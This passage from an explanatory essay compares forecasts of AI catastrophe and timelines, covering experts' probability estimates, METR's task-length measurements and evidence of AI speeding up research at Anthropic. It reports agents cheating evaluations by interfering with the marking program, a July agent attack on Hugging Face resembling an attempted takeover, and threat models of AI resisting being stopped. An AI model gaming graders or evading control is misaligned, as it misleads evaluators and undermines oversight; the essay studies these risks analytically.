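Some researchers think powerful AI is further away. In November 2026, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, put it at more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge, and that even Erdil's figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

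Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the claims that human-level AI is close and that it would be dangerous. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world, so making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into AI as they develop it. This second argument could hold even if he is wrong about how far language models can go.

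Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares LeCun's doubts about language models but takes the dangers of AI more seriously. He thinks AGI is unlikely soon because language models reason unreliably. He has also argued that unreliable AI can do serious harm long before AGI exists, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

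Marcus has also offered a bet that can be checked. In 2022, after Musk suggested that AGI would arrive by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that no AI would manage three of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks were to understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet. AI now looks more likely to manage the mathematical task. Constantin mentions hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month.

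Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, said in September that a 10% figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker. He is partly right, because Hinton, Christiano and Irving all admit that their numbers are judgements, but nobody has a scientific model that supports a low figure such as 0.1% either.

The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein thinks the danger comes from the people who control AI. Common Dreams quotes her as saying "There is no risk superintelligence is coming."

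| Speaker | Event | Period | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% | None |
| Christiano, 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | 6–12 months; 3 years | "Meaningful"; "high" | None |
| Christiano, 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | None | About 50% | Developers build AI as fast and easily as they can |
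| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | "More like" 10% than 1% | None; significantly above 10% at full speed |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | None |
| Hinton, from Digital Watch | Catastrophic harm | 20 years | 20% | None |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Human extinction | None in Semafor | 10% "not unreasonable" | None |
| Hubinger, 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% | None |
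| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of AI | None; outcome decided in 2–10 years | About 50% | None |
| Jurkovic | AI catastrophe | By the end of 2030 | 50% | Nobody slows development |
| Amodei, from Fortune | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | None |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Above 50% | None |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% | None |
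| Marcus, 2022 | AI manages three of five set tasks | By the end of 2029 | Offered $100,000 against | None |
| LeCun, October 2024 | AI threatens humanity | None | No number; dismissed the idea | None |

### Two forecasts on one scale

A constant hazard makes it possible to compare forecasts with different periods. If the hazard is λ a year, the chance that the event happens within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Turned round, this gives the hazard implied by a probability P:

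λ = −ln(1 − P) / t

Jurkovic's even odds cover about 4.1 years from late November 2026, which implies a hazard of 0.693 / 4.1, or about 0.17 a year. Hubinger's 10% over ten years implies a hazard of 0.105 / 10, or about 0.011 a year, roughly one-sixteenth of Jurkovic's. The chance in the first year is therefore about 15.6% for Jurkovic and about 1% for Hubinger.

Some of this gap may not be real disagreement, because the forecasts are about different things. Hubinger forecasts extinction, while Jurkovic forecasts catastrophe, which is broader. Jurkovic also assumes that nobody slows down, which Hubinger does not. Hubinger said "more than" 10%, so 0.011 is a lower bound on his hazard. Neither has claimed that the hazard is constant.

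By the same formula, Hinton's 20% over 20 years comes to a hazard of about 0.011 a year, close to that of Hubinger's 10%, even though the percentage is twice as large. Hinton's 10–20% over thirty years comes to between 0.004 and 0.007 a year. Christiano's latest answer, read as 10% over one year, comes to about 0.105, ten times Hubinger's hazard.

### What a quiet year proves

If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, that will be only slight evidence against the most alarming forecasts.

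If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of a quiet year is about 84.4% on Jurkovic's forecast and 99% on Hubinger's. A quiet year is likely on both forecasts, so seeing one is only weak evidence for Hubinger's. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds in favour of Jurkovic's forecast by 0.844 / 0.990, or about 0.85. Someone who found the two equally credible before the year would afterwards give Jurkovic's about 46% and Hubinger's 54%.

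Each further year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in Jurkovic's favour by 0.85. If none happens by the end of 2030, his forecast still has a probability of about 34%, even though its deadline has passed. Reaching odds of ten to one in Hubinger's favour would take about 14.5 such years, longer than either forecast covers. If the hazard starts low and rises, the early years provide even less evidence.

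Conditional forecasts are legitimate, but they are even harder to show wrong because their conditions may not be met. Jurkovic's forecast assumes that nobody slows down, so if developers do slow down and no catastrophe follows by the end of 2030, that won't show he was wrong. Christiano's roughly even odds apply only if developers build AI in the fastest way. He doesn't expect them to, so his forecast may never be tested.

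Predictions of human extinction are also hard to check, because nobody would be left to record that they had come true. Someone who says extinction will never happen will therefore seem right for as long as people exist to check, however large the risk was.

Vague words also make predictions hard to check. Christiano called the three-year risk "high" in November, but he had put it at 15% in September, and a steady risk of 10% a year would add up to 27% over three years. A listener who took "high" to mean 80% would wrongly think that three years without a catastrophe had refuted him.

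Forecasts of the steps that lead to a catastrophe are easier to check. Erdil and Kokotajlo will find out by the end of 2028 whether AI has become more competent than any human expert. With Kokotajlo's figure taken as 50%, the odds favouring him over Erdil would rise by a factor of 2.5 if it has, and fall by a factor of 1.6 if it hasn't. The second result would be about as informative as three quiet years are in the comparison between Jurkovic and Hubinger. Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The outcomes would show who understands the pace of progress, but not whether such AI is dangerous.

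Incidents can count as evidence too. According to Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the July attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover but lacked two main escalations, since the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. An incident with either escalation would support Christiano's account more strongly than another ordinary hack, because he identified both beforehand.

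### Whether the date keeps receding

Sceptics often say that AI's predicted arrival is always the same number of years away, and they have some historical support. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, but in 1985 they still could not.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, but AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. The study is evidence that people have long been bad at predicting the timing of AI progress, but it didn't cover predictions of catastrophe.

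In June 2023 Matt Clifford, who was advising the British prime minister on AI, told TalkTV that, given where he expected the models to be in two years, AI could pose threats able to kill "many humans, not all humans" through biological weapons or cyberattacks. He was predicting what models would be able to help people do, but headlines said that AI could kill many people within two years. That hadn't happened by June 2025, but Clifford's own prediction is hard to call a clear failure. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. When asked in the same interview when AI would surpass human intelligence, Clifford placed two years at the most bullish end of experts' predictions.

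The predicted date for AI smarter than people isn't simply receding, because several prominent people have cut their estimates of the time remaining by much more than the years that have passed. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had once thought such AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, and by 2026 he was saying that it might come within ten. Christiano, whom Semafor describes as a longstanding believer in relatively gradual progress, now gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) observed that Christiano's picture is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016, except for the timing.

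Others have moved their predictions both later and earlier. Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* popularized that date, said in late 2025 that his estimate had moved later, to around 2030. A year later he again expected superintelligence in 2027.

A nearer date isn't necessarily more accurate. These researchers and executives also read the same news and listen to one another. Hinton's alarm in November came from hearing Christiano, so their worries should not count as independent evidence.

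A predicted date can also move later without the forecaster doing anything wrong. If the risk of a catastrophe really is a steady 1% a year, the ten-year risk is the same after every year without one, but the ten years end a year later. An honest forecaster could repeat the same forecast every year for decades. The objection is much stronger against someone who is nearly certain of a disaster by a particular year, sees the year pass and then names another with the same confidence. Hubinger, whose estimate is a little over 10%, has not done this.

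### Motives

Many of the people who warn about AI earn their living from it, and a company that says its product may soon outthink everyone is also advertising that product. Infobae relays a similar point from Gizmodo, that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise funds, though Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to consider only that. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained in Common Dreams that an urgent warning from Meta's chief AI officer offered no concrete plan to stop or slow down, and he thought the public should stop taking its cues from the industry.

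But the sceptics have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI research slowed, and LeCun founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. A motive is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but it doesn't show that their argument is wrong.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and says, as a private citizen, that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which Constantin reports could take six to 12 months. A board seat could also make someone speak more cautiously. One commenter on a forum copy of his September announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, thought he had softened his writing. Another found the statement stark compared with his earlier ones, and thought the immediacy of the risk might have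 outweighed any softening. Tom's Hardware reports Coxon's broader claim that executives and researchers hold back in public and are much more candid in private.

People inside the companies also know things that outsiders don't. Infobae reports that three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data. According to Christiano, they reached a conclusion about the pace of progress similar to his, but could not publish the results. Access to private data is a reason to take insiders seriously, but outsiders can't check claims based on it. Insiders are also a selected group, because someone who thinks AGI is impossible is less likely to apply for a job building it.

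The press also selects which predictions to report. HeadTopics' *Experts Warn AI Apocalypse Risk Is Exceptionally High Within Three Years* lists Christiano, Hinton, Bill Gates, Amodei and Hubinger, but quotes no sceptics. Alarm does extend beyond a few famous names. CBS News reports that more than 1,300 AI company employees signed a July letter in favour of tools to pace development. But their letter doesn't support the HeadTopics article's description of a takeover as "imminent". The article also calls the threat "statistically probable" based on Hubinger's estimate, although a chance a little above 10% means that it probably won't happen.

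## Why many forecasters expect very capable AI within years

Most people who fear a catastrophe soon are thinking of AI models that don't exist yet. A forecast of catastrophe within a few years therefore usually depends on AI becoming far more capable in that time. As evidence that it will, people most often cite a chart from METR, the organisation that reviewed Anthropic's private data. The chart shows that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019.

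### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would take, not by how long the model runs. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For the rest, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks. Each AI agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve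 relating the agent's chance of success to the task's length.

On such a curve, the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are 1 to 1, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which they are 4 to 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% time horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% time horizon is only 27 minutes. These lengths are about 3.4 doublings apart, so each doubling cut the model's odds of success by about a third.

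A model with a two-hour time horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model also can't reach a long time horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

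### From 16 hours to a working year

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Most later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update put it at roughly 3.6 months. Forecasters can therefore choose a doubling time from about three to seven months.

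The choice matters less than one might expect. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. A full-time employee works about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. The number of doublings needed to get from 16 hours to each is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 and log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7.0.

Multiplying by the doubling time and counting from March 2026 gives these dates:

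| Doubling time | Tasks of one work-month | Tasks of one work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 3.6 months | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |

Even on the slowest of these trends, by 2030 AI would have a 50% chance of completing a single task that takes a skilled programmer a year. Someone who accepts the trend and thinks such AI would be dangerous already expects danger soon.

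The November update gives a newer starting point. According to Faisal, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If models could do 40-hour tasks in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, tasks that take a work-year are another 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach them in May 2028, about a month later than in the table.

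METR drew an exponential trend because it fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. That fit doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require a different sort of improvement from going from one year to two, and nobody knows which is harder. Someone who can manage a year-long project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, in which case later doublings could come faster. They could also come more slowly if spending and the supply of computer chips stop growing at their recent rate.

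### Why the newest measurements are shaky

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the set of tasks it used until November. To make an estimate, it needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the best models had begun to complete nearly everything. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. David Rein of METR told people to take the words "extremely noisy" literally.

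The November update, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so a work-week result depends partly on how well people can guess how long a job would take.

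Another problem is that an agent can sometimes cheat its way to a passing score, for example by interfering with the program that marks the task. METR searches for suspicious attempts automatically and by hand, and people then decide how to score them. These decisions can change a very capable model's estimated time horizon severalfold, because the curve fitted to its results depends largely on the longest tasks.

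These errors make little difference to the direction of the trend, which rests on many models measured over several years. They matter more when someone concludes from one high score that progress has suddenly accelerated. They also matter for the starting point of a forecast, because a model whose true time horizon was 8 hours instead of 16 would be one doubling further from every milestone.

### Half right is a low bar

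In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a model that fails half the time isn't doing the job. Few employers would keep a programmer with that record, and an AI attempting to take over a country might get only one chance.

Time horizons at 80% success are much shorter than at 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. But METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard mainly delays the dates. Four hours is two doublings short of 16, so at four months per doubling, AI would reach work-year tasks at 80% success in early 2029 instead of mid-2028.

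There is no useful measurement of time horizons at 99% reliability. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to that level gives about seven seconds, but METR would need many more very short tasks to check this. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at lower reliability. Marcus is right that nobody has shown this, and the difference between high and lower reliability matters most for work in which a single mistake has serious consequences.

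### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are also easier to define than most jobs. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can mark the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists further differences that METR acknowledged in its original paper. None of the tasks involves working with or against other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. He concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

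METR's own findings support part of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Its human testers were also new to each project and took longer than someone who knew it well, so METR thinks its task lengths are probably longer than experienced staff would need.

Witkin goes too far, though, if the models that do well on METR's tasks also improve quickly at other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found exponential growth in these areas too, but the starting points were very different and the data less reliable. METR expects time horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model could complete a programming task that takes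 a person a week and still fail at a different kind of task that takes a few minutes.

Judgement seems to be one of AI's weak spots. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a normal part of its researchers' work. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In July, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

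The main technical reason is that developers train models partly by rewarding successful answers. That works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer at once. This method is harder to apply to choosing research projects, which may take a year to prove worthwhile. Irving told Reed that the biggest uncertainty in his forecast was whether models would stay much better at easily checked work than at "fuzzy" tasks. He thinks people count too heavily on this gap to slow AI progress. A model that could do all the engineering in AI research would give human researchers more time for the decisions it makes badly.

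### How long a task AI can do inside an AI company

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a more specific objection to METR's chart, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is more generous than the company's because he adjusted it for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's.

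Naam acknowledges that if the trend is exponential, even a large gap means a shorter delay than one might expect. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If real work always lagged METR's tasks by that much, AI would manage work-year tasks in early 2030 instead of mid-2028. His more important claim is that the gap is widening. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict.

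Results at lower success rates look different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend.

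So agents at OpenAI seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. They still handle much shorter tasks than the best models in METR's chart. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50% success rate on tasks of a little over two hours, while the best models on METR's tasks reach 50% at a work week. OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses, because OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

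The averages also hide large differences between kinds of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they managed 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. A person still has to do or supervise the rest.

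### When AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolating METR's chart assumes that progress continues at its current rate. Many of the shortest forecasts assume that it will accelerate because more capable AI will make AI research faster, an idea known as recursive self-improvement.

Faster research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, because discoveries usually get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose AI does all the research, and a model twice as capable does twice as much each month. If each doubling of capability requires k times as much research as the one before, it takes k/2 times as long, so progress accelerates only if k is less than 2.

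If k is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 9, 6.75 and about 5 months. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds

12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months.

Some resource would run out long before the doublings became instantaneous, but progress could be extremely fast for a while. If k is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the work and keeps improving. If k is exactly 2, the pace stays constant. Much of the argument about an "intelligence explosion" is about whether k is above or below 2, and nobody has measured k well.

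Two things could weaken the feedback even if k is low. The first is a shortage of chips, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. A company running 20,000 AI researchers might find most of them waiting for the same computers. The second is any task that AI can't speed up, because it limits the whole process. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes only coding 12 times faster, the researcher's output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85.

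The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure how well AI converts money into research progress. METR used a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, much of it spent on ideas that failed, and cost roughly $2,500.

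Six AI models then tried to improve on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. The best of the six made more progress than people for the same money only on budgets up to about $3,300. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the contest covers one small part of AI research. Still, the results suggest that, until recently, AI could contribute very little to the harder problems without people. The gap between the older and newer models also shows how quickly such results can go out of date.

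### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's 11-week visit to Anthropic, which ended on 29 October 2026. METR's researchers examined data on staff and computing power, reviewed results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its conclusions a week after the visit.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence was an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores (results on standard tests) into one. Since October 2025, that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

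Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's reservations. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

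Even if the doubling is real, AI may not have caused all of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models) was not the explanation, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR had access to private data that the economists lacked, but could not share most of it.

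Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing the causes of the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free access to their models.

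Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document released with the model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR says its own figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

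The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading the report that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said more cautiously that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a weak staff survey and overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

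Most of the help still comes from AI working as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. The ratings may be consistent with the company only doubling its pace, because people may be 12 times faster at some tasks and no faster at the tasks that delay the project.

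Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to ratings the company itself made with help from its models. Thezvi relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The second date is more doubtful, because a share can't keep growing exponentially near 100% and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first quarter.

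A few months earlier, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd still thought it was too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating, partly because Claude Mythos was a single data point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. An improvement in training methods can speed up progress for a year or two without starting a feedback loop.

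METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more data. Thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The evidence is good enough to take that possibility seriously, but one company's benchmark scores over one year can't show whether the next doubling will be easier or harder than the last.

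### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasters draw very different conclusions from this evidence, and part of the difference is about what they are forecasting.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027 | None |
| Todd, from thezvi | Claude does nearly all of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 | The trend in Anthropic's data continues |
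| Irving, June 2026, from Reed | Superintelligence | About 2028–2029; 10–20 years possible | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

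Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In April 2026 he and his colleagues used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for METR's time horizon, close to the middle of the usual range. He forecasts an earlier date than simple extrapolation would give because he expects AI to speed up its own development.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and its two questions about general AI show how much the definition matters. The first requires one AI system to pass a form of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. The second requires a harder Turing test and the ability to assemble a model car from written instructions. Software could therefore take over AI research before any system met the second definition, because robots still couldn't handle small plastic parts.

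Forecasts for the harder question have also moved a great deal. In 2020 Metaculus forecasters expected such a system in roughly 50 years. By the end of 2024 their median was about 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. The expected wait fell by decades and then stayed at around six years while AI improved rapidly. Perhaps the forecasters had already expected the improvement, or thought it mattered less for robots than for code.

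The Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Treating the two medians as one person's forecast gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of 80%. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the same person could expect AI to outperform most programmers by 2030 and still give 2050 as the date for AGI. Researchers' answers in AI Impacts' survey also depended on how the questions were worded.

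People often mention OpenAI's goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028 alongside these forecasts. It is a company target, so it should carry less weight than a forecast, although OpenAI can spend a great deal of money trying to meet it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Many forecasts of AI's capabilities can now be checked against results, including the trend in METR's paper. METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from there, the best models of September 2026 would have reached about nine and a half hours, while doubling every four months would have brought them to about 33 hours. The time horizon of a work week that METR reported in November is much closer to the faster trend, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

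Some people had expected even faster progress. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. If METR's noisy estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is roughly right, models passed eight hours in February 2026, about half a year after Greenblatt's date. His forecast for 2026 was too low. According to thezvi, he expected AI to speed up research that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

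*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made predictions specific enough to grade. It forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the middle of 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% that August. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. According to Naam, the original forecast was that by late 2026 models would complete software tasks that take people months, while METR's latest result is for tasks that take about a week.

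However, thezvi thinks the doubling at Anthropic puts reality several months ahead of the scenario on research speed. This combination fits poorly with the scenario's account of progress, in which AI speeds up research by becoming able to do long projects alone. Anthropic's researchers seem to have got much of the benefit earlier, from assistants that still need supervision. The combination could also mean that METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high.

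Most other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of about 10%, and specialists gave them about 25%.

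The specialists did better on these questions, which is a reason to give more weight to their views on the pace of AI. It is weaker evidence of which group is right about catastrophe. Across all subjects in the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists. It also found that people who were more accurate in the short term did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

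People also underestimate AI progress most often on benchmarks, because developers have a strong reason to train for a test once it becomes popular. The forecasters who were too cautious about mathematics might still be right that progress will be slower in work that nobody can score automatically. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google are early evidence for that view, and METR's failed test designs also support it.

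## How capable AI could lead to a catastrophe, and how likely that step is

An AI model that can do a year's programming work on its own would cause a catastrophe only if something else also went wrong. People who warn about AI mostly describe three ways this could happen. Someone could use AI to carry out a biological or cyber attack. AI systems could pursue goals that nobody intended and resist anyone who tries to stop them. Or people could gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take back control.

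### Misuse for an attack

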